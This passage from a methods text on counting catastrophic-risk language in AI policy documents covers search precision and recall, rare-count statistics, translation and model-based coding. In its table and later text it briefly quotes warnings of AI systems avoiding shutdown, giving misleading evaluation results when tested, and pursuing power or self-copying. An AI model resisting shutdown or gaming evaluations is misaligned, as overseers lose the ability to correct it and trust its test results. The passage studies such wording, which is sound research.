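Footnotes and reference lists are easier to deal with. One entry in the bibliography of *Superintelligence Strategy* contains the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, so a search for "extinction" would return a hit even if the word appeared nowhere else in the paper. The July 2026 report of the UN's scientific panel has nine pages of references. A word count would treat any title there containing "catastrophic" as the panel's own language unless the researcher removed those pages first.

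### Missed passages

A missed passage is harder to notice than a false hit because the computer displays nothing. The executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is a good test because it is only three pages long and can be checked line by line. "Catastrophic" occurs once, where the panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "Extinction", "existential", "loss of control", "lose control" and "losing control" do not occur, although the panel discusses control of AI several times using different words.

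The table below lists the relevant wording and the hits from searches for the core terms, the near terms, and any word beginning with "control". The last two rows are false hits.

| Wording in the summary | Core terms | Near terms | "control…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "catastrophic outcomes" | hit | – | – |
| "controlling the technology" | – | – | hit |
| "controllability of future AI systems" | – | hit | hit |
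| "retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems" | – | – | hit |
| no guarantee that agents "will not violate instructions" | – | – | – |
| "avoid being shut down" | – | hit | – |
| "misleading evaluation results" that favour a system's continued operation | – | – | – |
| agents that work with "little or no human oversight" | – | false hit | – |
| countries that "control critical inputs" for AI chips | – | – | false hit |

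On this fairly generous reading, seven sentences are relevant, and the core terms match one of them, or 14%. Including the near terms raises the number of matches to three but also adds one false hit. Including words that begin with "control" raises it to five, with a second false hit. No likely term list would match the sentence about misleading evaluation results, in which the panel describes AI systems that recognise when they are being tested.

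The result also depends on whether a passage is a sentence or a paragraph. The seven sentences belong to three paragraphs, and the sentence containing "catastrophic outcomes" is in the same paragraph as four of the others. If the researcher counts paragraphs, a search for the core terms finds one of three, or 33%. The researcher therefore has to publish the unit along with the words.

Journalists described the panel's warnings in their own words. Rudaw (2026), a Kurdish news outlet, reported the scientists' warning that nobody could guarantee AI would remain under human control. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, wrote that nobody could rule out catastrophic harm. Neither "human control" nor "catastrophic harm" appears in the executive summary, so counting terms in press coverage would be a poor substitute for counting them in the summary.

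### Precision and recall

Researchers measure these two kinds of error with precision, the share of hits that concern catastrophic risk from AI, and recall, the share of relevant passages that the search finds.

Suppose a search of one year's documents produces 40 hits, and a reader judges 24 of them relevant. Precision is 24/40, or 60%. If the documents contain 60 relevant passages in all, and each relevant hit comes from a different one, recall is 24/60, or 40%.

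Suppose drafters replace some core terms with near terms the following year. They still discuss the subject in 60 passages, but the search finds only half as many as before.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages | 60 | 60 |
| Relevant hits | 24 | 12 |
| False hits | 16 | 16 |
| All hits | 40 | 28 |
| Precision | 60% | 43% |
| Recall | 40% | 20% |

Relevant hits have halved, and a researcher who looked only at them would conclude that governments had lost interest. The raw total has fallen by less because the false hits about floods and wildlife remain. The number of relevant hits equals recall multiplied by the number of relevant passages, so a change in either can produce the same fall. Steady recall therefore matters more than high recall in a study of trends. A list that finds 40% of the relevant passages every year will correctly show whether they are becoming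 more common, unlike one that finds 80% one year and 40% the next.

Officials do think about vocabulary. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people in and around government, including UN staff, and grouped their remarks on language under the theme of influence.

Measuring precision only requires reading the hits. Measuring recall takes far more work, because it means looking for relevant passages in all the text the search did not return. Suppose the 60 passages lie in a corpus of 3,000 paragraphs, and each of the 40 hits is in a different paragraph. The other 2,960 paragraphs contain the 36 missed passages. A random sample of 300 of them would contain between three and four missed passages on average, but by chance it might contain two or six. Finding two would lead to an estimate of about 20 missed passages and a recall of 55%, while finding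 six would lead to an estimate of about 59 and a recall of 29%. A sample of this size therefore can't reliably show whether recall has stayed steady or halved.

The passages on AI in resolutions and communiqués are often short enough to read in full, which is better than sampling. Researchers then need to sample only the long expert reports. They can do this more efficiently by taking a larger sample from paragraphs that contain a near term or a word such as "control", where missed passages are more likely, and then adjusting the totals to account for the larger sample.

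### Boyd and Wilson's search

The closest precedent for this kind of count is Boyd and Wilson's search of the UN Digital Library. Of the 97 mentions they found, 30 did not concern nuclear war. Those 30 covered all other dangers and existential risk in general, so probably far fewer concerned AI. Boyd and Wilson urged UN members to address AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions, much as those countries already address nuclear war and asteroids.

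Ninety-seven is a very small number for such a large library. UN documents may rarely deal with threats to humanity's survival, or they may describe them in other words. The preamble to the 1968 treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons, for instance, refers to the "devastation that would be visited upon all mankind" by a nuclear war, a phrase that none of the core terms would find. Even the figure for nuclear war could therefore be too low. Without an estimate of recall for each danger, it is also hard to know how far to trust the comparison between them, because diplomats may use the word "existential" more readily about some threats than others.

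A total covering many years also favours older subjects, and it cannot show whether mentions of AI were rising. Nuclear weapons have been on the UN's agenda since the 1940s, while the General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI four years after Boyd and Wilson published. The library holds ambassadors' letters as well as resolutions, so a mention may not reflect anything UN members agreed on.

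A repeat of the search today would find more hits. *Our Common Agenda* came out the year after the study and, according to the summary for effective altruists, explicitly uses "existential risk" and "long-termism". One document that uses such a term many times could noticeably increase a total of 97, so it is worth reporting the number of documents with a relevant hit as well as the number of hits.

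### Counting in translation

Translators working between the UN's six official languages do not always translate a term the same way. The French title of the International AI Safety Report, for example, changed between editions. The UK government's French summary of the interim edition, *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée*, translates "safety" as "sécurité". Its summary of the full edition, *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), uses "sûreté" in the title but still has "sécurité" in the header on the first page. The English word was "safety" throughout, so a French search for "sûreté" would make a change in translation look like a new idea in 2025.

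In Spanish, "seguridad" means both "safety" and "security". The UK government's *Informe internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA* (2025) uses it for "safety", but a Spanish search for the word would mix AI safety with cybersecurity and national security, which an English search can keep separate.

Search terms translated with a dictionary can miss the words that a document uses in another language. In the United Nations' *Informe preliminar del Panel Científico Internacional Independiente sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the subtitle uses "con base empírica" for "evidence-based" and "repercusiones" for "impacts". Both are sensible translations, but a search for "impactos" would miss the second. Abbreviations can also differ. In the French version of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Interim Report*, the International Atomic Energy Agency is "AIEA", so the search term "IAEA" from the review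 of nuclear analogies would miss it, although "CERN" would still work.

Stems have to be chosen separately for each language. French "catastrophe" and "catastrophique" share a beginning, but in Spanish the accent moves between "catástrofe" and "catastrófico", so a single stem will miss one of them if the search distinguishes accented from unaccented letters. The French "contrôle" can mean an inspection as well as control, so counting it would add false hits from texts about auditing. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so software has to split the text into words before anyone can calculate hits per 100,000 words.

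The available text also varies by language. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has the executive summary in all six languages but the full report only in English and French. A count across languages would compare the full report in English and French with only the summary in the other four.

A count of English terms measures only the English text. A resolution that says "disastrous" in English might use the equivalent of "catastrophic" in Russian. To check whether a result depends on using the English text, researchers can compare the paragraphs with relevant hits, and a sample of those without, with the same paragraphs in another official language. This is fairly easy for UN resolutions because their operative paragraphs have the same numbers in every language.

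## Turning counts into rates and trends

After discarding the false hits, the researcher has a count of relevant hits for each document, and a few of these counts are usually above zero. The researcher can combine them into a yearly figure in several ways, and different methods can show opposite trends. For terms as rare as "extinction", any apparent trend may also well be due to chance.

### Four measures of frequency

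The raw count, or number of relevant hits, tends to grow with the amount of text. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed this in *Fightin' Words*, using US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's raw counts from the other's, "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words, because Republicans had spoken more. They add that journalists often make the same mistake by comparing a word's hits in two newspaper archives without checking how big each archive is.

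Dividing a document's hits by its length in words and multiplying by 100,000 gives its rate per 100,000 words. One mention in a 500-word resolution gives a rate of 200, while twenty mentions in a 70,000-word report give a rate of about 29. The resolution's rate is about seven times the report's, although most readers would say the report covers the subject more fully.

The document share is the percentage of documents with at least one relevant hit. It measures how widely a term has spread, and a document that uses the term twenty times counts the same as one that uses it once.

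Prominence is where in the document the term appears. In a UN General Assembly resolution, readers are more likely to notice "catastrophic" in the title or in an operative paragraph, where the Assembly makes its requests, than in the fifteenth clause of the preamble. Reporting a separate total for each position avoids having to choose weights for a combined score. If a preamble mention gets one point, for example, it is hard to justify giving a title mention three points rather than ten.

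In the invented example below, the first year has ten 500-word resolutions, four of which use a core term once, in an operative paragraph. The second year has nine 500-word resolutions, none of which uses a core term, and one 70,000-word report that uses core terms twenty times.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 4 | 20 |
| Rate per 100,000 words | 80 | 27 |
| Average of the documents' own rates | 80 | 3 |
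| Document share | 40% | 10% |
| Hits in operative paragraphs | 4 | 0 |

The raw count is five times higher in the second year, but every other measure has fallen. Counting resolutions and reports separately would prevent this confusion, but documents of the same kind also vary in length. For texts that governments have agreed on, the document share and the position of each hit are probably the most useful measures, because a communiqué often has only one sentence on a subject.

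Accurate measures of the same trend can differ widely in real data too. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) studied 9,821 annual reports of British listed companies. Between 2020 and 2025, the number that mentioned AI as a risk rose about 23-fold, from 28 to 643. The share rose less, about 15-fold, from 2.8% to 41.2%, because the collection had also grown. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained what they classed as substantive discussion of an AI risk, with a specific mechanism and concrete measures against it.

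### Too few hits for a trend line

Suppose a researcher has one agreed text of 10,000 words for each year from 2019 to 2022, and three texts of that length for each year from 2023 to 2026. The researcher finds no relevant hits in the first 40,000 words and six in the later 120,000, four of them in 2024 and two in 2026. The rate rises from 0 to 5 hits per 100,000 words.

A straight line fitted to the yearly rates is the usual way to show a trend, but it is of little use here because a single occurrence of the word can change the slope so much. The rates are 0 for every year except 2024 (13.3) and 2026 (6.7), and the best-fitting line rises by about 1 a year. It also implies an impossible rate of −1.1 in 2019. If the 2019 text had contained the word just once, that year's rate would have been 10 and the slope would have dropped by four-fifths.

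The zero count in the early texts is compatible with no rise in the term's rate. If a term has an underlying rate and its occurrences are independent, the chance of finding none when one expects *m* is e^(−*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3. It follows that after no events in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and researchers use it for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. For the 40,000 words of early texts, the limit is 3/40,000, or 7.5 per 100,000 words, which is higher than the later rate of 5 per 100,000.

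*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no events" report to ask how thorough the search was as well as how many patients took part. Both questions apply to term counts too. If the term list finds only half of the relevant passages, the limit on their true rate doubles to 15.

The two periods can also be compared directly. If the rate never changed, each of the six hits had a 120,000/160,000 chance, or 75%, of falling in the later period, simply because that period has more text. The chance that all six did is 0.75⁶, about 18%. This is the conditional test, so called because it takes the total of six as given. Fay (2022), in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, gives the general form. If the later rate is *θ* times the earlier one, and the periods contain *n* and *m* words respectively, each hit falls in the later period with probability

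*nθ* / (*nθ* + *m*)

Fay doubles the result for researchers who would have reported a fall as readily as a rise, which gives 36%. The formula also gives a 95% range for *θ*. In this example, the later rate could be as low as 0.39 times the early rate, so a fall of 60% is consistent with the data. The range has no upper limit because the early count is zero.

The conditional test is conservative, perhaps too conservative. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) revisits a classic case in which a buyer finds no weed seeds in one sample of clover seed and three in another of the same size. The conditional test, which holds the total count fixed, gives a probability of 0.25 for a difference at least that large. The paper's alternative lets the total vary and estimates a common rate from both samples. It gives a probability of 0.088 that chance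 would produce a difference at least that large relative to its standard error. The same procedure gives about 7% for the six hits.

That test gives a somewhat stronger case for a rise, but a researcher has to choose it before seeing which test gives the better answer. A corpus of this size could also rarely show whether the rate rose. With no early hits, the conditional test needs 11 later hits to bring the one-sided probability below 5%. If the true rate had risen from zero to 5, the later texts would contain 11 or more hits only about 4% of the time. Failing to reach the threshold is therefore very weak evidence that the rate stayed the same.

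### Hits that come in clusters

All these calculations assume that hits are independent, which is clearly false in real documents. A drafter who has written "catastrophic" once is much more likely to write it again, so four hits in one report may reflect a single decision to discuss the subject.

*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme example, the name "Matilda" in 409 works of British fiction. Male authors used it 56.7 times per million words and female authors 20.2 times. Two standard tests that treat words as independent put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below 0.0001. But the name occurs in only five of the books, and the male authors' figure comes entirely from one novel, which contains all 408 of their uses. Three tests that treat books as independent, rather than words, gave probabilities of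 0.19, 0.44 and 0.78.

The simplest remedy is to count documents. Suppose that one text from 2024 contains four of the six invented hits and two texts from 2026 contain one each. Three of the 16 documents then have a hit. If we shuffled the documents at random between the periods, keeping four early and twelve late, all three would fall in the later period 39% of the time. If one document contained all six hits, the figure would be 75%. This method is called a permutation test, and *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) supports it on the grounds that a corpus can reasonably be a random sample of texts but hardly of words.

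The early zero is also weaker evidence when we count documents instead of words, because the forty thousand words come from only four documents. That is too few for the rule of three, which is an approximation for larger samples, but the exact calculation is easy. If 53% of all such documents contained the term, four in a row would still lack it 5% of the time.

A second check is to remove each document in turn and recalculate the rates. Without the 2024 text, the later rate drops from 5 to 1.8. If the six hits had been in six different documents, removing any one document would have left a rate of about 4.5. The check takes a few minutes, and the result should accompany any trend based on so few hits.

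Resampling, or the bootstrap, extends the idea. Each sample consists of 12 documents drawn at random from the 12 later ones, with each document replaced before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The rate is calculated for thousands of such samples, and the middle 95% of the results gives the range. For the later texts that range is roughly 0 to 12. The 2024 document is missing from about 35% of the samples, and about 3% contain no hits. The method cannot help with the early period because none of its four documents has a hit. Every sample therefore gives a rate of zero, which makes the early rate look certain even though it is the least certain number in the study.

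Larger collections allow a statistical model. The simplest model for counts, the Poisson, assumes that if documents of a given length contain *μ* hits on average, the variance from document to document is also *μ*. Real texts usually vary more than this. In a negative binomial model the variance is

*μ* + *μ*²/*k*

where a smaller *k* means heavier clustering.

The choice of model can decide the result, as *Modeling clustered frequency data II* (2025) shows with the word "actually" in recorded conversations of British people aged 70 and over. Pooling the words by sex gives 0.77 uses per thousand words for men and 2.84 for women. But one man contributed 277,953 of the men's 522,671 words and seldom said "actually". Averaging the speakers' individual rates gives 1.23 for men and 1.21 for women. A Poisson model estimates the men's rate at 27% of the women's (95% range 24% to 30%), while the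 negative binomial model estimates it at 102% (41% to 164%).

An expert report of several hundred pages can dominate a pooled rate, just as that one talkative man did. Negative binomial models therefore suit collections of hundreds of documents, but they would not work for the invented example. A group with no hits gives an infinite ratio between the periods, and 16 documents, 13 of them without a hit, are too few to estimate *k* reliably.

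### Comparing two groups of texts

Researchers often want to compare many words at once, for instance to find which ones distinguish texts after 2022 from earlier ones. The standard tool is the log-likelihood ratio. *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) proposed it because older tests exaggerate the significance of rare words. Those tests approximate word counts with the bell-shaped normal distribution. In Dunning's example, a word is expected to appear 0.1 times in a sample of 100 words. The chance of finding it at least once is 9.5%, but the normal approximation gives 0.22%, which is about 40 times too low.

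Suppose a word occurs *k*₁ times in *n*₁ words of one group and *k*₂ times in *n*₂ words of the other. Let *p*₁ = *k*₁/*n*₁, *p*₂ = *k*₂/*n*₂, and let *p* be the rate in both groups together. With *L*(*p*, *k*, *n*) = *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, the statistic is

*G*² = 2[ln *L*(*p*₁, *k*₁, *n*₁) + ln *L*(*p*₂, *k*₂, *n*₂) − ln *L*(*p*, *k*₁, *n*₁) − ln *L*(*p*, *k*₂, *n*₂)]

It compares how well the data fit two separate rates with how well they fit a single shared one. A value above 3.84 corresponds to a probability below 5%. For a rare word the formula reduces almost exactly to

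*G*² ≈ 2[*k*₁ ln(*k*₁/*E*₁) + *k*₂ ln(*k*₂/*E*₂)]

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the counts one would expect at the shared rate, and a group with no hits adds nothing to the sum. The six invented hits have expected counts of 1.5 and 4.5, so *G*² is 12 × ln(6/4.5), or 3.45, and the probability is about 6%. That is much lower than the conditional test's 36%, partly because the 3.84 threshold is itself an approximation for larger samples. For counts this small an exact test is safer. *Fishing for Exactness* reached a similar view about Fisher's exact test, a close relative of the conditional test, after comparing the two approaches on rare word pairs from the *Wall Street Journal*.

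Log-likelihood does not account for clustering. McEnery and Hardie (2012) explain that the calculation uses only four figures, a word's count in each of the two sets of texts and the total number of words in each set, so it ignores how many documents contain the word. If the 2024 text had used the term ten times instead of four, *G*² would have been 6.9, with a probability below 1%, but the number of documents containing the term would still have been three. Dunning acknowledged that neighbouring words are not independent but thought the dependence faded quickly with distance. That is a poor assumption for "extinction" in a chapter about extinction, though it may be fair for common words in news reports. In *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, Lijffijt and colleagues recommend tests based on the word's rate in each text. *CEECing the baseline*, an earlier study of personal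 letters written over several centuries, found that the choice between log-likelihood and resampling whole texts changed which differences over time appeared significant.

Log-likelihood measures how surprising a difference is and says little about its size. The obvious measure of size is the odds ratio, and for rare words it behaves badly. In the Senate speeches on abortion, the odds of a Republican using "baby" or "babies" were 5.4 times a Democrat's, but for "April" the figure was 7.4. Any word that only one party used had an infinite ratio. Monroe and colleagues therefore add some imaginary text to each group before comparing them. If this text contains *A* words, of which *a* are the term in question, and the term's real counts are *y*₁ and *y*₂, the log-odds ratio is

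*δ* = ln[(*y*₁ + *a*) / (*n*₁ + *A* − *y*₁ − *a*)] − ln[(*y*₂ + *a*) / (*n*₂ + *A* − *y*₂ − *a*)]

They then divide it by its approximate standard error:

*z* = *δ* / √[1/(*y*₁ + *a*) + 1/(*y*₂ + *a*)]

The researcher sets *a* from the word's frequency in a large background collection, so that common words get more imaginary occurrences than rare ones. These imaginary occurrences pull the estimates towards no difference, and it takes plenty of data to overcome that pull. With this adjustment, "babies" and "women" rank high among the words that divided the parties, and oddities such as "April" rank lower.

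The invented figures show how much this matters for a rare term. Suppose the background rate is 5 per 100,000 words. Adding 20,000 imaginary words to each period gives *a* = 1, an odds ratio of 3 and a *z* of 1.0, about half the 1.96 that researchers usually require. Adding only 200 words gives *a* = 0.01, an odds ratio of about 200 and a *z* of 0.5. The odds ratios differ greatly even though the documents are the same. Both *z* scores indicate weak evidence, although the formula for the standard error is rough when a count is zero. The method also treats words as independent, so it too needs a check on whether one document is responsible for the result.

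*Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics* (Koplenig, 2019) rejects all significance tests on collections of text because the collections are not random samples. The objection has some force here. If a corpus contains every G7 leaders' text on AI, the difference between no hits and six describes those texts completely, and there is no larger population to generalise to. A p-value can still help assess whether drafting habits changed, since it indicates how easily unchanged habits could have produced the same pattern. It seems reasonable to report it for that purpose, after the counts themselves, without treating 5% as a dividing line between real and unreal changes.

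### Choosing a date for the break

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is probably a better dividing point for news coverage than for intergovernmental documents. Newspapers publish every day and can react within a week, whereas governments may agree only a handful of texts on AI in a year. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about AI became much more frequent from January 2023, with a larger increase in articles on short-term risks than on long-term ones. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) also compared coverage before and after the release.

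A trend is easier to find by chance when the researcher chooses the starting date after looking at the data, and there is always some event near that date to explain it. Suppose a term appears four times over the eight years from 2019 to 2026, with equal amounts of text in each year and no underlying change. The chance that all four appearances fall after 2022 is 0.5⁴, or 6%. But a researcher who will accept any date before which the term never appeared needs only the first two years to be empty, and the chance of that is 0.75⁴, or 32%.

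Economists have the same problem. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which is commonly thought to have slowed economic growth because growth slowed after it. A researcher who chooses 1974 for that reason has used the data to pick the date, so the ordinary test for a change at a known date is no longer valid. One sound alternative is to calculate the test for every possible date and compare the largest result with the largest results that chance would produce. With a small corpus, a researcher can estimate those chance results by shuffling the documents among the dates many times and repeating the whole search each time.

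Even long series often give no clear answer. Hansen examined 99 years of American economic growth, from 1889 to 1987, and estimated how far one year's growth carried over into the next. The estimate was −0.12 up to 1929, 0.60 from 1930 to 1947, and 0.05 afterwards. Although these estimates differ widely, Hansen's test, which doesn't require specifying when a change occurred, could not reject a constant value. In simulations where the value did change, the test detected the change in only about 30% of cases. A series of eight annual figures, most of them zero, would be far less informative.

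ChatGPT's release was at least an outside event, so a researcher who chose it as the dividing line before opening the documents could use the ordinary test. But almost everyone who studies AI policy already has an impression of what happened in 2023, and that impression usually influences the choice. The date also has to allow for drafting time. In the annual reports that Jaworski and Sutton studied, the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4.8% in 2022 to 9.8% in 2023 and 30.4% in 2024. Most reports published in 2023 covered financial years that had ended in 2022, so the largest increase came a year later than a dividing line at ChatGPT's release would suggest.

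Even a convincing break in the trend around 2023 would not show what caused it. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the Bletchley Declaration and the General Assembly's first general resolution on AI all came within 16 months of ChatGPT's release. Three or four documents a year are too few for any test to separate the effects of these events.

### What to publish with a count

A published count should let readers repeat it and see how fragile it is. That requires the list of documents (with their dates, versions and lengths), the exact search terms, the rule for judging a hit relevant, and the estimates of precision and recall. Jaworski and Sutton's paper is a good model. It includes the full keyword list and reports a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.97 for mentions of AI risk, measured on 474 hand-checked passages. It also keeps the incomplete figures for 2026 out of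 comparisons between years. Because a company can file the same report more than once, it gives the main results both per document and per company. The two are almost identical for 2025, but for the partial 2026 data they are 66% per document and 72% per company.

The results themselves fit in a small table, with a separate one for each kind of text and for the near terms. For the invented example it would look like this:

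| | 2019–2022 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4 | 12 |
| Words | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Relevant hits | 0 | 6 |
| Documents with a relevant hit | 0 | 3 |
| Most hits in one document | 0 | 4 |
| Rate per 100,000 words | 0 | 5 |
| Rate without that document | 0 | 1.8 |
| 95% range if hits are independent | up to 7.5 | 1.8 to 10.9 |
| 95% range from resampling documents | cannot be estimated | 0 to about 12 |

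With only six relevant hits, the researcher should also print all six sentences and show where each appears in which document. If a particular date divides the periods, the researcher should explain why and say whether that date was chosen before the counts were known.

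## Classifying passages with topic models and language models

A word search misses ideas that drafters express in unexpected words. For example, it would miss the UN scientific panel's sentence about AI systems giving misleading test results, which a person would recognize as being about control. Topic models can help by grouping similar sentences without a list of subjects set in advance, and language models such as ChatGPT or Claude can sort passages according to written instructions. Both make mistakes, and when the subject is rare, the wrong results can easily outnumber the right ones.

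### Topic modelling at Trinity College Dublin

Golpayegani and colleagues used BERTopic, a program that Maarten Grootendorst published in 2022. It turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups similar sentences and describes each group by the words unusually common in it. A sentence about switching off a runaway system could be grouped with one about "loss of control", although the two share no important words.

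The Trinity team ran the program on each of its 13 documents separately. Two members with expertise in law and computer science then gave the clusters short labels, first independently and then by consensus. They agreed on 100 different labels for the EU documents and 58 for the others, with 26 common to both groups. A legal researcher also coded six of the documents by hand, noting concepts that were both present and important. This produced 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six documents. Combining the hand codes with the program's topics gave the team 157 distinct concepts, which it sorted into ten themes.

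Risk is prominent in the results. It is among the main hand codes for the OECD Recommendation and the EU's AI Act, and both groups of documents had topics on the risks of AI. Two of the ten themes concern risks and harms. One covers problems that a single organisation can manage, such as discrimination and breaches of confidentiality. The other covers harms, such as those to democracy and human dignity, that nobody yet understands well enough to leave to individual organisations. None of the ten themes is about extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. "Human oversight" is a main code for the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, but most clauses on oversight deal with ordinary product safety. The team was also studying what institutions regard as success with AI, so it had little reason to create a separate theme for a remote disaster.

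A topic model can miss a rare theme whatever the researchers are looking for. By default, BERTopic needs at least ten similar passages to form a topic, and it leaves many of the rest in an outlier group that researchers usually ignore. If each of the 13 documents contained one sentence about AI escaping human control, a single run on all the text might group the 13 sentences into a topic. A separate run on each document would include only one such sentence, and would either discard it or add it to a larger topic such as risk management. If the model finds no theme about catastrophe, probably none of the documents discusses it at length, but this is very weak evidence that they don't mention it.

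### ChatGPT and the three phases

Turobov and colleagues used ChatGPT to help identify themes in their 714 documents. The analysis went from initial codes to themes, which the team reviewed manually before combining them. They separately mapped the connections between themes as a network.

They divide the results into three phases. From 2016 to 2018 the organisations were optimistic, and UN documents described how AI could "serve the global good". Between 2019 and 2021 they gave more attention to complications, and NATO developed ethical principles for military AI. From 2022 to March 2024 they tried to balance innovation with governance, and the UN wrote of the "joint responsibility" of governments, companies and universities.

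The last phase includes the 2023 public debate about extinction, but the account of that phase describes no shift towards catastrophic risk. The key messages for the UN include sovereignty, security, human rights and sustainable development, and those for the OECD include identifying and reducing risks across sectors. The closest passage condemns weapons that choose their own targets, but it is about human authority over killing rather than AI escaping control.

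A sequence of phases is hard to test with selected quotations. Turobov and colleagues also quote recent UN documents that promise "accelerated economic development and other gains", which sounds as optimistic as anything from 2016. To show that optimism had declined, they would need to apply the same codes in every period and report the share of passages given each code. Summarising by theme is also a poor way to find a rare subject. If 1% of the passages in several hundred documents concern catastrophe, the subject could easily be left out when a model and its users reduce the documents to half a dozen main themes.

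### Rating documents against a list of risks

For finding a rare subject, describing it to a language model and asking whether each text covers it makes more sense. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) piloted this approach on more than 950 documents from AGORA, the largely American archive of AI laws and policies. It used a list of 24 risks, or "subdomains", that MIT researchers had compiled from 74 earlier classifications. The resulting map now covers more than 1,000 documents.

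The model scores every document from 1 to 3 on each subdomain. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, and describes no specific measures against it. A 3, or "good coverage", means it explicitly describes measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* gives these definitions, along with an instruction to count a document only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, a law that creates an AI regulator does not cover "governance failure" unless it describes how regulation might fail.

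Language models do not draw that distinction reliably. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its model tends to give documents too much credit when they contain governance-related language. Its *AI Governance Map* discards the high result for governance failure, explaining in the notes that the model had not interpreted the term accurately enough. Even so, the study of federal documents lists governance failure among the most widely mentioned risks, in 267 of 684 documents. In a study of catastrophic risk, the equivalent mistake would be to treat every clause on human oversight as a warning about loss of control.

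The researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the result but no agreement scores. Six documents are also far too few to test a rare category, because if one document in twenty mentions a risk, a sample of six will usually contain no examples. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still in progress and relies on spot checks in the meantime.

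The usual measure of agreement between coders is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of passages on which two coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when a subject is rare. Two coders who each flagged 2% of passages at random would agree on about 96% of them, almost always because neither had flagged the passage, and their kappa would be about zero. If each flagged 20 of 1,000 passages and had 10 in common, they would agree on 98% of passages, but their kappa would be 0.49.

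Two related projects applied the same 24 risks to other kinds of text. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) studied 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. A keyword search first found passages containing terms on AI and its risks, a language model then coded those passages, and people reviewed the classification of every company on every risk. The reviewers could correct the model's mistakes, but the model was never given passages that contained none of the keywords.

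The second project, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), tested eight models on ten reports of harm involving AI. Two reviewers classified the reports separately and then agreed on the right answers. On the 24 subdomains, the models that scored below the reviewers' rate of agreement with each other did so by about one report. The researchers acknowledge that with only ten reports, this gap could easily be due to chance.

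### Breadth and depth

The study of federal documents uses these ratings to separate breadth from depth. Breadth is the share of all documents that score 2 or 3 for a risk, meaning they mention it. Depth is the share of those documents that score 3. The 684 documents, which include proposed and enacted measures, all had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They are national texts, so only the method applies to OECD, G7, G20 and UN documents.

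No subdomain is called "catastrophe" or "extinction". The first four rows below show the closest subdomains, and the last row shows the most widely mentioned risk.

| Subdomain | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 33% |
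| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 43% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25% |
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22% |

Almost nine times as many documents mention security vulnerabilities as mention AI pursuing its own goals. However, documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals are slightly more likely to discuss that risk in detail. A depth figure based on 38 documents is unreliable, because rating four of them differently would change it by more than ten percentage points. Still, the example shows why it is worth recording both how many documents mention a risk and how often they discuss it in detail.

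The definition of AI pursuing its own goals includes systems that seek power or spread copies of themselves, which is close to active loss of control. It also includes any system that acts against its users' wishes, however trivial the result. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" overlaps with passive loss of control, in which people hand over key decisions, but also covers individuals who feel unable to shape their own lives. The appendix mistakenly swaps the definitions of mass harm and fraud, although the counts match those in the main text.

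MIT's list sorts risks by type rather than severity. Saeri and colleagues describe a survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if current practices continued. Adding up the four nearest subdomains would therefore not produce a count of documents that warn of catastrophe. To get one, a researcher would have to ask the model how severe the harm is, whether AI causes it, and whether the author is warning of the danger or dismissing it.

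The scale would also need to change for intergovernmental texts. Communiqués rarely have room for clear procedures, so almost every one that mentioned a risk would score 2. An expert report might discuss extinction for a whole chapter without proposing any measures. That discussion would be too long for a 2 but wouldn't meet the requirements for a 3. It seems better to record the length of the discussion and the presence of measures separately.

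### When most flagged passages are wrong

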